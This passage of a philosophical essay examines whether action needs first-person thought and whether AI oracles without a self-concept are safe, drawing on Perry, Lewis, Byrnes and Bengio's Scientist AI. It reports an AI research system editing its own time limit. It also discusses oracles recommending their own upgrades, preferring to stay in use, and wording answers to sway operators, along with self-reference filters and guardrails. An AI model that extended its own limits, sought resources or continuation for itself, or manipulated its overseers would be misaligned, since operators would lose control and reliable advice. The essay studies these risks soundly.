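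Later accounts differ on how well the developers contained the system. The 2024 report describes "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning few barriers around the software. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled sandbox and an edit that raised the time limit from two hours to four.

Research since then also gives some idea of how much such a system gains from compute and review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a later version wrote better papers when given more compute per paper, at least according to the team's automated reviewer. The team submitted three papers to a workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance, but people had picked out the most promising work at each stage. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an earlier independent test of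 the original system, found that five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Another, meant to save energy, improved accuracy but used more computing resources.

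## Whether action requires first-person thought

In the worked example, the oracle ranked plans for the advising system without knowing that it was that system. Many philosophers would expect this ignorance to interfere with action. They hold that a person can know everything about a situation and still not do what it calls for, because she hasn't realised that the situation is hers. If all action requires first-person thought, and giving advice is an action, then an oracle without such thoughts could not give advice about anything, including its own hardware.

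### The messy shopper and the two gods

The debate usually starts from a story that John Perry told in 1979 and that Ninan retells in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* Perry pushed his trolley along a trail of spilt sugar in a supermarket, hoping to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realised the sugar was coming from his own trolley, and he turned the torn sack upright.

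Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, without realising that he was that shopper. He kept walking until he thought "I am making a mess". *Acting Without Me*, by Cappelen and Dever, quotes a passage in which Perry concludes that if we replace "I" with any other way of referring to him, we no longer have an explanation of his behaviour. He therefore calls "I" an essential indexical. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", which refers to different things depending on who uses it, where and when.

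A person can think of himself by name, just as by description, without realizing that he is thinking of himself. In another of Perry's cases, an amnesiac called Rudolph Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolph Lingens and learns that Lingens has been to Paris, but he still believes that he himself has never been there. The oracle that had read test results for a model called K, without knowing that it was K, was in much the same position.

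David Lewis published a more extreme case in the same year. Two gods know every proposition true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which one he is. Lewis argued, as Torre and Weber explain in *What is Special about De Se Attitudes?*, that if someone can know every true proposition and still be ignorant of something, what he lacks is not knowledge of a proposition. Critics replied that Lewis assumed his conclusion, because "proposition" is a technical term and anyone who thinks "I am on the tallest mountain" expresses a proposition will deny that the gods know every true one. Torre and Weber avoid this objection by speaking of objective knowledge, meaning information that anyone could have from any standpoint. It seems possible for a god to have all such information and still not know which god he is.

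Sceptics doubt that these cases show anything special about "I". Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, the best-known sceptics, tell a version in which a shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When she learns that Superman is Clark Kent, she stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. Her new belief explains her change of behaviour just as Perry's did, but nobody concludes that "Superman" is essential to action. Ninan, who thinks first-person attitudes are special, agrees that Perry's story does not show what makes them special.

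### Acting without "I"

*Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever 2017) argues against the claim that every explanation of an action is incomplete unless it includes a first-person attitude. Its main example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. On the usual account, François believes that François is about to be shot and that he is François, and infers "I am about to be shot". He wants not to be shot, thinks "if I duck under the table, I will not be shot", and ducks.

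Cappelen and Dever explain an action without using the first person. François believes that François is about to be shot, and that François will not be shot if François ducks under the table. He wants François not to be shot, so he ducks. They regard this as a perfectly good explanation. Their opponents claim that every possible action requires first-person thought, so a single action with a complete explanation of this kind would refute them.

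A bystander could have the same beliefs and the same desire and not duck. Cappelen and Dever answer this objection with the action inventory model, in which each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. The agent forms intentions in the third person, such as that François duck, and acts only on those that match an action in its inventory. The bystander may intend that François duck, but only François can perform that action. Cappelen and Dever offer the model as a proof of concept and don't claim that people work this way.

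Cappelen and Dever give the example of Robbie the Robot, which has a map of the world centred on the middle of the earth. Robbie appears on the map as "R", and the map represents R like any other object. When someone runs the program "put book on table", Robbie finds the book nearest to R, activates the motions that close the gap between R and the book, and moves the book. Robbie represents itself, but they say there is no sense in which it knows which object it is. Robbie's wiring ensures that the motors it activates are the ones attached to R.

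They also warn against assuming that an agent must think about everything its actions depend on. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that a quantity calculated from the ball's apparent angle above the horizon changes at a constant rate. Few players have any beliefs about this quantity, and they don't need any as long as their eyes and legs are suitably connected.

Perry himself came close to this view. His *Thought without Representation* (1986) starts with someone reaching for a cup of coffee. She has to move her arm according to where the cup is relative to her, yet she is not one of the things she sees. Perry suggests that she needs no idea of herself to do this, because she always sees where things are relative to her, and the arm she moves is always hers. A creature that only acts for itself can leave itself out of its thoughts. It needs to represent itself once it also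 gets information about itself the way it gets information about others, as Perry did when he followed the sugar.

### Replies to the sceptics

José Luis Bermúdez replied that the impersonal explanation must leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* gives a simplified version of his argument. An explanation is incomplete if someone could have every attitude it mentions and still not act. François could have all the impersonal attitudes and still not act, because he might believe he is not François. So the impersonal explanation is incomplete, and the missing part seems to be the belief "I am François".

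Daniel Morgan answered in 2019 with an idea from Ruth Millikan. An active self-name is a name that someone uses in thought for a person whose behaviour she knows how to control directly. If François thinks of himself under such a name, the thought that this person should duck is already linked to his control of his legs. Unlike "I", the name has a reference that doesn't depend on context. Millikan asks, "What has know how to do with indexicality?" Bermúdez's doubt then becomes much harder to describe. François would have to believe that the person he moves directly, and thinks of as the person he moves directly, is someone else, which amounts to believing that he is not himself.

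The objection that Millikan has only renamed first-person thought would have some force, since people may well express an active self-name with the word "I". But the connection that Millikan describes is a skill, and the amnesiac Lingens has it too, because he can walk out of the library without finding out who he is.

Cappelen and Dever have two further answers to Bermúdez. The simpler one is that many explanations of action don't mention the agent. Herman sees that Nora is in danger, believes that she will be safe if the door is closed, and closes it. None of these attitudes refers to Herman, so mistaking himself for someone else can't keep him from acting.

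Their other answer is that almost any belief can block an action. Alex wants water, believes there is water in the glass, and picks up the glass. She wouldn't if she believed that lifting it would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but an explanation of drinking doesn't have to include a belief about torture. We explain what people do under normal conditions, and someone who doubts that he is himself is not in a normal condition. This reply is convincing for François at the table, but less so for an AI system, for which not knowing its own identity might be normal.

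In Ninan's example, he and a companion are walking in the woods when a bear starts to chase him. They agree about all the relevant facts, including that Ninan will be mauled unless he curls up into a ball, and both want him to survive. Ninan curls up, and his companion calls for help. If people who believe and want the same things behave in the same way, other things being equal, the two should have done the same thing. Ninan thinks they act differently because they differ in who they take themselves to be.

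The action inventory model implies that "Ninan curls up" is available only to Ninan. Ninan objects that both hikers can perform the ordinary action of curling up, and asks why only one of them does. Cappelen and Dever reply that shared beliefs and desires need not lead to the same kind of behaviour under every way of classifying it. A more direct reply, also consistent with the model, is that both hikers want Ninan to curl up and his companion to call for help, and each does the part that he or she can do. Neither sees any point in the companion's curling up. This seems a reasonable explanation, but it does not solve the problem that interests Ninan most, which is whether the contents of beliefs can explain both agreement and action. He sets aside whether agency as such requires first-person attitudes.

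Stephan Torre challenges the model more directly. In his example, Susan sees David's trousers catch fire. David drops to the ground and rolls, while Susan runs for a fire extinguisher. Suppose that Susan's brain has a wireless connection to the part of David's brain that controls his movements, but she doesn't know this. "David stops, drops and rolls" is in her inventory of available actions, and she wants it to happen, but she still runs for the extinguisher. Torre concludes that having an action available is not enough, and that an agent must also know which actions are its own.

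Cappelen and Dever accept that Susan might not use her hidden ability, but deny that people act only when they believe they can. A runner may be certain that she can't finish a very long race, yet keep running and finish it. They attribute the difference between David and Susan to habit, because David has moved his own body since infancy, while Susan has never practised moving it. This is plausible, but it concedes part of Torre's point. Something has to connect an agent's intentions with the actions it can perform. That could be a belief, a habit or a wire, but a list of possible actions isn't enough.

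Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, defends the narrower claim that many common human actions require an awareness of how things stand in relation to oneself. He leaves open whether every possible action does. Smith and Jones may both want to raise Smith's arm, but Smith can simply raise it, while Jones has to reach across and lift it. Prosser thinks that Lewis's gods, who know every fact about who stands where, would lack the special access to their own position that they would need to act.

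By contrast, Morgan (2023) argues in *Islands of Perspectival Thought* that action requires "now" but not "I". Ofra Magidor describes someone who intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. She doesn't need to form an intention about reaching, because processes below the level of thought can select that movement, just as they select the movements of her shoulder blade. Morgan accepts that this may be action without "I". But someone who knows that a meeting starts at three will stay in her chair until she also thinks that it is starting now.

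### Companies that act without a self

In *Acting Without Me*, Cappelen and Dever argue that companies act without having first-person thoughts. For example, Apple wants to sell more phones, believes that a lower price would help, and cuts the price. It has no point of view in space from which things are near or far, and no body to keep track of. Cappelen and Dever also imagine that Apple has a policy of never recording information about Apple. It could still know which raw materials go into phones, want phones to sell well, and buy the materials cheaply.

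Cappelen and Dever argue that companies themselves act, not just their employees. They point out that we praise, blame and reason with companies much as we do with people, and they argue that attempts to distinguish real action from corporate action tend to be circular. They add that we would still have said that we act if each of us had turned out to be a kind of company, with tiny staff inside pulling cords to move our hands.

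The example is less decisive than they suggest, because the employees can think "I" even if Apple can't. Someone at Apple signs the order for materials, and she has to know that she herself is the one who must sign. They could reply with another of their cases, in which every member of Apple has died and software that the company authorised earlier takes over Yahoo when its share price falls far enough. But a critic will doubt that the software, or what is left of Apple, is acting. The ordinary case supports the more modest claim that a plan can pass through an organisation and the person who carries it out can supply whatever first-person thought it requires.

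### Recommending and acting

An oracle recommends a plan by telling its operator what would achieve a goal, and the operator carries the plan out. Suppose the oracle writes that the laboratory should quadruple the computing capacity of the advising system. The director reads this, thinks "I will order the chips", and orders them. If Perry was right that action requires first-person thought, someone has to have a thought like the director's, but it need not be the oracle.

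In Perry's supermarket example, Perry could have stated a plan that he couldn't carry out, because he didn't know that he was the shopper making the mess. Suppose the manager had asked him, while he was still following the trail, how to stop the mess. He could have answered, "Find the shopper with the torn sack and turn the sack upright." The manager could then have looked round, seen the sack in Perry's trolley and turned it upright himself.

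The same is true of Ninan's hikers. They behave differently, but if a ranger asked them what each hiker should do, both would say that Ninan should curl up and his companion should call for help. They agree because they believe the same facts and want the same outcome. Ninan's example is a problem for theories of action because this agreement doesn't specify which hiker each of them is, and a recommendation can leave that out too.

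Lewis's gods would also make good oracles. If a builder asked which of the two mountains most needed a shelter, either god could answer correctly, even if the mountain was his own and he didn't know it. The oracle in the worked example likewise used only objective knowledge, such as the budget, the yield of screening and the returns to compute. To recommend an upgrade for itself, it needed only to describe the recipient as "the advising system", and the operator could find out which machine that was.

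The operator does need some knowledge of her own position. If the director didn't realise that the report was about her own laboratory, she wouldn't act on it. A technician has to know that the rack in front of him is the one on the order, and if the plan is to install the chips in March, someone has to notice that it is now March. Morgan's "now" is therefore no harder to provide than Perry's "I".

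Cappelen and Dever consider a weaker version of their opponents' claim, on which every action requires a first-person thought in someone, somewhere. They doubt that this version is interesting, because an action would be connected this loosely to almost any belief. It may well be too weak as a general theory of action, but it is the version that matters for an oracle, because people decide what to do with the oracle's answers.

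### Is giving an answer an action?

The oracle produces one answer out of the many it could have produced, and a critic may say that this choice is itself an action. If so, and if all action requires first-person thought, the oracle must at least think "I will give this answer", and the division of labour with the operator does not remove the need for first-person thought.

The sceptics would reply that the system's construction determines whose answer it is. A program usually sends its text to a channel called "standard output". Every program can use the same name, because the operating system connects it to the channel of whichever program is running. The program doesn't have to pick out its own channel from the others, so it can't pick the wrong one. Cappelen and Dever say Robbie's designers could take the same shortcut. If Robbie's arm is fixed in place, Robbie can move it whenever an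 object arrives at a certain spot, without representing that the arm is there or that it belongs to Robbie.

Torre's case of the hidden connection is consistent with this reply. Susan fails to move David because her ordinary way of acting doesn't lead her to use the connection. A question-answering system, by contrast, ordinarily works by printing the answer it selects. It also doesn't need to judge when to answer, since it starts when someone submits a question.

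It is unclear whether the system acts in the relevant sense. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie plausibly doesn't act while it only follows commands. They begin to speak of action after they give Robbie its own goals, in the form of target maps that it tries to make the world resemble. An oracle that answers when asked is closer to the earlier Robbie. But an oracle that searches through thousands of plans for a good one does more than follow a simple command, so it is better not to rely on the claim that it doesn't act.

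Even if the critic is right that the oracle must think "I am giving this answer", it need not think "I am the advising system". The analyst who recommended two more posts for Department F knew that she was writing the report, and could have begun it with "I recommend". But she didn't know that Department F was hers, and she couldn't have worked that out from knowing that she was the author. Similarly, the oracle would knowingly be recommending resources for itself only if it also thought that it was the system the answer recommends improving.

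In practice, an oracle that recommends upgrading the laboratory's advising system may be close to recognizing that it is that system. If it knows that it is answering a laboratory's question, and reads that the laboratory puts all such questions to its advising system, it can infer that it is the adviser. It could not infer this without a first-person premise if Lewis was right that two gods could know every fact about their world without knowing which god each of them was. Steve Byrnes discusses whether his self-unaware oracle could derive a first-person view from other knowledge. In either case, the oracle can recommend the upgrade without inferring that it is the adviser.

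The critic's objection is stronger against an oracle that chooses its words for their effect on the reader, because such an oracle must connect the answer it is composing with the answer whose effects it predicts. If it predicted only that "the answer the director reads on Monday" would persuade her, and didn't connect that answer with the present one, it would have no reason to change its wording. But a programmer could build in the connection. The program could estimate what would happen if the director read each possible text, then print the text with the best result. It would then choose its answer for its effects without needing to think of the answer as its own.

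### Systems that carry out their own plans

The philosophical dispute matters more if the laboratory takes the advice to drop its scientists' sign-off. The system then orders experiments itself, and no person thinks "I will order this one" before an order goes out. A philosopher who holds that all action requires first-person thought must say either that the system has such thoughts or that it doesn't act when it places an order. Cappelen and Dever can say that it acts as Robbie does. The orders are the same on either view, so observing them will not show who is right.

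Prosser's narrower claim doesn't settle the matter either. He is mainly concerned with agents that use their bodies to act on what is around them, and a system that sends orders over a network has no body. But he also mentions a creature in a computer-generated world, which could have something equivalent to nearness to the objects there. His claim could therefore apply to software too, depending on whether the system has to keep track of its own position among the things it acts on, for example to avoid shutting down the machine it is running on.

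Part of the disagreement is about words. Prosser uses an undemanding notion of belief, on which something believes whatever we can usefully suppose it believes when explaining what it does. By that standard, a program that always writes to the right channel might count as believing that the channel is its own. "Standard output" behaves rather like an indexical, since it refers to a different channel in each program that uses it. Cappelen and Dever would see such a program only as good engineering. They accept that one could define first-person states as whatever states produce action, but point out that the claim that action requires them would then be true by definition and uninformative. The claim also wouldn't help us determine whether a system recognises itself in a file about the laboratory's adviser.

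The examples also concern possible designs, which may be unlike any system people have built. Robbie has no first-person states because its designers left them out, but nobody writes a language model's representations by hand. The model learns from text in which people constantly say "I", and it may pick up something like first-person thought even if its task could be done without it. Finding out whether a particular model has done so requires experiments on that model.

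## Oracles built without a concept of themselves

Some researchers have hoped to make oracles safe by keeping first-person thought out of them. Steve Byrnes proposed this in a July 2019 forum post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. He described the post as preliminary brainstorming and asked readers to find problems with it.

### A world-model with no "me"

The core of Byrnes's oracle is a world-model, a program that estimates which events are likely and what tends to follow from what. Developers would build it through self-supervised learning, which means hiding parts of a huge body of data, such as words on a web page, and adjusting the program until it predicts the hidden parts well. Byrnes had three systems in mind: a far more powerful descendant of the language model GPT-2, an algorithm loosely based on the human neocortex, and an imaginary computer with unlimited power running Solomonoff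 induction, an idealised way of finding the simplest account that predicts all the data.

Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world-model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. An agent trained by reinforcement learning does not meet this definition, because it learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and so has to distinguish its own actions from everything else that happens.

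A self-unaware oracle could still know a lot about the machine it runs on. If that machine were a supercomputer in Mexico, the oracle might learn from news stories that a research project was using the supercomputer. The oracle would not conclude that it was that project, because its world-model would contain nothing for the word "me" to refer to. Byrnes compares this with David Hume's view that you can't derive an "ought" from an "is", contending that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person view. Lewis's two gods are an extreme case of this.

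The oracle doesn't represent itself as receiving questions, so the operator can't ask it for advice. Instead, a simple program searches the world-model for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. In this scenario, a university scientist might find that combining an immune therapy with a blood therapy cures every cancer. The program saves the scenario to disk, and the operator reads it and tries the combination.

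Byrnes concludes that manipulation, self-preservation and all the other drives Omohundro described, including acquiring resources, "seem to be completely out of the question" because the oracle doesn't know it is a calculation running on a physical machine. This is a reasonable claim about what the oracle would do on its own behalf, since a system that doesn't represent its answers as events in the world can't choose them for their effects.

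One reader of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* thought self-knowledge was the wrong focus, because a system is an agent if it chooses its outputs by their predicted consequences, whether or not its memory contains the sentence "I am running on this specific computer". The reader also thought that adding that sentence to a system that only reports its predictions would not make it an agent. Byrnes replied that this might be true, but he hoped self-unawareness would be easier to verify. Engineers might mark some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, then prove that the two never mix.

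Even if they succeeded, they would have shown only that the oracle doesn't seek resources for itself. Its answers could still recommend giving it more resources.

### News about an oracle in Mexico

Byrnes describes how the oracle could come to reason about itself. Suppose its operators publish the cancer cure and let the oracle keep reading the internet, where it finds news stories about an oracle in Mexico that cured cancer. It adds this system to its world-model and tries to predict what the system will do, as it would with anything else in the news. It may even read its own source code. Its predictions about itself will be imperfect, because an exact prediction would require it to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end.

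The operators then ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone cures Alzheimer's disease within ten years. Byrnes suggests that the answer might begin with the scientists in Mexico consulting their oracle. The oracle's answer then includes the oracle itself, described in the third person, much as the analyst's report included her own department as Department F. In a slightly longer version, the scientists would first buy their oracle more computers.

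Byrnes was more worried that the oracle might predict that the oracle in Mexico would manipulate people, and so write manipulative answers itself. He thought this extremely unlikely because he saw nothing that would cause such a specific mistake. But the internet contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that manipulate their operators, and an oracle trained on all of it could easily learn to make that prediction.

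Byrnes also recommends asking the oracle about its own improvement. The operators describe a self-unaware oracle to it, or even give it a video of itself at work, and ask how scientists might make "this type of system better". A good answer might well include faster chips and more memory, which would be a substrate-directed plan that benefits the system that wrote it. Byrnes considers this a selling point because it would help the oracle keep up with systems that rewrite their own code. He also suggests asking the oracle to help design a safe agent. So he expected a system with no concept of itself to give useful advice about strengthening systems like itself, and he considered this quite safe as long as people could verify that the system was self-unaware.

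For other questions, Byrnes proposes a precaution that I will call the no-oracle query. The operators ask for the least improbable scenario in which the cure comes from "a group with no access to any AI oracles". This excludes the scientists in Mexico and any upgrade to their oracle from the answer. But if the condition applies only at the start, the least improbable way for such a group to cure Alzheimer's might be to build an oracle first. Byrnes also suggests that the oracle could consider a world with no AI at all, which would close this gap.

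The no-oracle query limits what the answer may contain, so it would work just as well on an oracle with an accurate concept of itself. Its drawback is that the laboratory in the worked example would never hear about the upgrade.

### What people will do and what would work best

Byrnes's oracle predicts what people will do, whereas Armstrong's tool looks for the plan that would work best. These are different questions, and they can have different answers even when the same world-model supplies all the probabilities:

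prediction query: find the plan with the highest (chance that people follow it) × (chance that it then succeeds)

best-plan query: find the plan with the highest (chance that it succeeds if people follow it)

Suppose 5% of laboratories like the one in the worked example would spend $3 million on compute for their advising system, and the other 95% would spend everything on screening.

| Plan | Laboratories that follow it | Chance of success if they do | Chance of both |
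|---|---|---|---|
| everything on screening | 95% | 36% | 34% |
| $3 million on compute | 5% | 47% | 2% |

A best-plan query returns the plan with the upgrade, because 47% is more than 36%. A prediction query returns the plan without it, because a laboratory is far more likely to succeed in the usual way than to buy the compute and then succeed. None of these numbers depends on the oracle having a concept of itself, so removing that concept would not affect Armstrong's argument about best plans.

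A prediction query can also return the upgrade if enough people are likely to buy it, which in this example means more than about 43% of laboratories. An oracle trained after such purchases became routine would describe them much more often than one trained when few laboratories used AI. Similarly, if laboratories commonly let their advising systems order experiments without approval, a scenario in which a laboratory succeeds will often include this step, whether or not it was a good idea.

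The two kinds of query are more likely to give the same answer when the goal is difficult. Suppose a laboratory working on a much harder disease has a 0.1% chance of success without the upgrade and a 10% chance with it. If only 5% of laboratories buy the upgrade, the chance that a laboratory buys it and succeeds is 0.5%, while the chance that it succeeds without buying it is less than 0.1%. The prediction query now returns the upgrade, even though few laboratories would buy it. An operator who asks for a scenario in which something very unlikely happens is asking the oracle to find whatever could make it happen. Curing cancer and curing Alzheimer's may be such goals.

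Byrnes suggests checking that the probability of a scenario isn't outlandishly small. This would help here, since the operator would learn from a figure of 0.5% that the scenario is far from what laboratories usually achieve. He also worries that a scenario's description might leave out something important. For example, the least improbable way for cancer to disappear might be a plague that kills everyone, and the description might not mention the deaths. He proposes asking follow-up questions, such as how a therapy would affect people's lifespans. A laboratory could similarly ask how many others had accidents after they stopped requiring their scientists' sign-off.

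### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but objected that nobody knows how to build one. He thought that the descendant of GPT-2 and the brain-like algorithm could both turn out to be self-aware. The brain-like algorithm sounded to him like a description of humans, who are self-aware. A system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects it, so training for good predictions may produce this knowledge. Shah saw no way to tell in advance whether a particular system would acquire it.

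Byrnes's comparison with Hume does not answer this objection, because training does not work by deduction. Even if no one can deduce a first-person view from third-person facts, training keeps whatever internal structure improves the predictions. A structure that tracks the system's own outputs might do so if those outputs or their effects appear in the data.

Byrnes accepted some of the criticism. He had written that the world-model of his imaginary computer would not contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction", but he added a correction saying that this example was wrong. The computer chooses a predictive algorithm, and it isn't obvious that the chosen algorithm would be self-unaware. He also withdrew his claim that any system is self-unaware if it takes in data, performs a deterministic computation and gives an answer.

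In the discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes sketched a design that might meet the objection. Programmers would list a vast number of possible world-models, none containing anything labelled "me" or "my actions". A simple controller would raise or lower each model's probability as data arrived, then select the best one. Byrnes admitted that this was unrealistic. Leaving out the label would probably not be enough either, because a variable called "the program in Mexico" could still serve as an active self-name, in Millikan's sense, if it had the right connection to what the system can do.

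Another reader thought it would be enough to keep information about the system out of its data, but doubted that anyone could do this thoroughly. The reader had worked for a company that stripped personal details from its advertising data. The stripped data met the legal standard for export from the EU, but the company later found that it could still narrow a customer's identity to three people on average. Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data would be very hard. He wanted instead to hide the system's internal workings from its world-model and leave any effects it had on the world in the data. But the data would then still contain most of what an oracle needs to recommend its own upgrade, such as reports on how well it performs.

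About two weeks after the original post, Byrnes replaced it with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, in which he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". He had come to think that a system might predict less well if it couldn't tell how it had arrived at its beliefs. More importantly, he thought self-supervised learning could produce a safe oracle even if the oracle was self-aware.

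Byrnes's new proposal relied on restrictions that people could impose from outside. They would choose all the training data in advance, freeze the world-model after training, and limit the system to answering questions. They would also ask only questions that left out advanced AI, such as how someone might design a better solar cell if there were no AGIs (systems with general, human-like intelligence). Byrnes had given up the requirement that the oracle be ignorant of itself, but he kept a version of the no-oracle query. He still thought it was better to ask what humans would do than to ask a superintelligent biologist for a cure, because humans look for cures that people would want, while the biologist might exploit a loophole in the definition of "cure". In a later note at the top of *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he wrote that he was no longer excited about this direction either.

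Byrnes still had some interest in self-unaware systems, however. In an October 2019 forum discussion about AI systems that make predictions, he claimed that self-unaware systems were automatically safe, or at least comparatively safe, though he didn't think self-aware systems were automatically dangerous. The person he was debating expected most ways of building self-unaware systems to be brittle, and suspected that what mattered was whether a system behaved like an agent. This person also asked why it would be a problem if a system noticed similarities between its own hardware and its operator's thoughts and actions, and suggested that self-awareness might be different from awareness that one can affect the world.

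Byrnes's example in this exchange was a world-model so easy to understand that people could browse it themselves, without asking it anything. Such a model is probably as unlike an oracle that acts in its own interest as a system can be. But if it included the laboratory's budget and the returns to compute, someone browsing it could still conclude that the laboratory should buy more chips for the system that advises it.

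### Filtering out self-reference

In 2023 a newcomer to AI safety took up Byrnes's idea and proposed turning existing language models into "selfless agents", which doesn't require a new kind of world-model. A language model writes an answer, then checks whether the answer refers to the model itself. If it does, the program discards the answer and asks for another. The same model does the checking because a less capable checker could miss hidden references.

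An action can protect an agent without mentioning it. For example, an agent might decide to prevent internet outages, which would also help to keep it running. The proposal therefore requires the agent to explain its actions, and the program discards any action whose explanation refers to the agent. The rest goes into a permanent memory that the program inspects after every action, and if it finds a self-reference there, it shuts the agent down. The proposal includes no tests and acknowledges that the method would not stop an agent from seeking power, since the agent could still decide that taking over the world was the best way to reach its goal.

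The filter would not reliably catch an oracle's advice about its own hardware either. Suppose the oracle in the worked example recommends spending $3 million on compute for the advising system, and explains that better advice will make each test more likely to succeed. This explanation is complete and doesn't mention the oracle in the first person. A model that doesn't represent itself as the advising system has no basis for rejecting the answer, while a model that does will reject it even though the purchase is the laboratory's best plan. The second model would also reject advice to replace the advising system with a better rival, which an operator would particularly want to hear.

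### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a much more detailed plan for a system that answers questions without being an agent. The system, called Scientist AI, has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data. The other takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

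The 2025 plan describes Scientist AI as having no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals. This sounds like Byrnes's oracle, but the plan relies much more on the absence of goals. It attributes agency to intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system can do) together. Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. They remove goal-directedness and, as a further precaution, restrict affordances by limiting the system to calculating probabilities. They do not include self-knowledge among the three properties, and they treat situational awareness as something that often develops when a system has all three and a memory that lasts between observations.

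Scientist AI would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. The team recognises that this may not be enough, because a hidden agent inside the system might work out its situation from the wording of a question. They advise leaving the AI out of the question or, if that is impossible, stipulating that it has no effect on the world. This stipulation resembles Byrnes's no-oracle query. They also warn that if a stipulation contradicts the system's data, the probability of any answer is undefined, and the system could give any number without being wrong. It would therefore be safer to ask about a laboratory that happens not to use AI than about a world in which nobody ever invented it.

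In the same plan, Bengio and colleagues also warn against asking for plans of action, as the best-plan query does. They write that this could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even in a system with no reward to maximise, because picking the plans most likely to succeed may have much the same result. They add that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, carrying out its answers and telling it what happened.

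The follow-up is even further from Byrnes's idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions, to forecast the effects of its own published answers. For example, it must be able to estimate how likely an event would be if the system announced a 70% chance of it, which matters when a prediction could make itself come true. The Predictor therefore needs variables that represent its own answers, the kind of information Byrnes wanted to keep out of the world-model. It may still not represent the answers as its own, since "the deployed Predictor" could be just another role description, but the argument for its safety does not depend on this lack of self-reference.

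That argument depends mainly on how developers train the Predictor. They use a fixed set of data and never reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor for the effects its answers would have. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training and call the resulting system disinterested because it has no stake in what happens. It may predict that an answer will lead the laboratory to buy more chips, but its training does not favour answers that have this effect.

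The developers also label the training data so that the Predictor doesn't adopt other people's goals or treat their claims as facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would have to assess separately whether it was true. This would help an operator considering an upgrade, because the Predictor should not simply accept a chip maker's claim that quadrupling an advising system's compute will double its yield. The paper describes what the labelling has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished method, and it recommends combining Scientist AI with other safeguards.

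Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before the system releases it. It estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm that the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues then give an upper limit on the probability that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind this guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

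R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were ten, the limit would be one in 100,000. The team argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. Neither number depends on whether the Predictor has a concept of itself. Neither has been measured, however, so the limit is only as reliable as these arguments.

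The limit also doesn't cover every way people might use the Predictor. The 2026 design leaves any planning to a scaffold, ordinary code that people can inspect. A laboratory could write a scaffold that asks the Predictor for the chance of success under each possible budget and prints the budget with the highest chance. With the figures from the worked example, the scaffold would print a recommendation to spend $3 million on the advising system. If the Predictor were itself the advising system, it would have helped recommend its own upgrade without preferring any of the budgets.

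The guardrail would block this recommendation only if it made a harm the designers had specified more likely. It would probably allow buying a few chips, but it might block letting the advising system order experiments without approval if the designers had included laboratory accidents among those harms. Bengio and colleagues state that their argument does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, so the laboratory would have to decide which plans the scaffold may compare and how much weight to give its scientists' review.

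## What changes when a system knows it is the adviser

A plan made for the laboratory benefits the oracle only when both happen to need the same thing. In one case in the worked example they didn't, and the oracle recommended its own replacement. An oracle that knew it was the adviser and wanted the adviser to grow could favour the upgrade in every answer, whether or not the chips would help, and its mistakes would then all favour it too. People who think self-knowledge is the real danger usually have this kind of oracle in mind, and they are right that it would be much worse than one that benefits by accident.

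*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) similarly divides situational awareness into five levels. From lowest to highest, a system identifies itself as an AI, recognises a test, understands its own training, reasons about how its outputs will affect its future existence or deployment, and predicts its own behaviour. The paper places the critical safety concern at the top two levels. A system can identify itself as an AI without having any plans about itself.

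### What first-person knowledge adds

An oracle needs a goal beyond the operator's to favour itself over a better replacement, and it needs self-knowledge only if that goal refers to itself. Suppose training has left the oracle with a preference for staying in use. It could then recommend keeping the present adviser despite a rival's better returns, but only if it knew that it was the present adviser. Without that preference, it would recommend the rival even if it knew its own role. A model that had learned to think highly of a system called K, however, would favour K without knowing that it was K. Experimenters can look for the difference by changing the labels.

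A system that knows the director will read its answer can also word the answer for its effect on her. Suppose she acts on reports that open with one clear figure and ignores reports that open with caveats. The oracle might put the 47% chance of success first and its doubts about the estimate last. It doesn't need a selfish goal to do this. If it scores answers by the operator's goal, whether the laboratory finds a drug, it already has a reason to choose the wording that gets the better plan carried out. An oracle that scores answers only by how well they inform her has no reason to play down the doubts. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it considers the effects of its answer when choosing it, and "consequence-blind" if it does not. A consequence-blind oracle could know how the director reads reports without using that knowledge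 to choose its answer.

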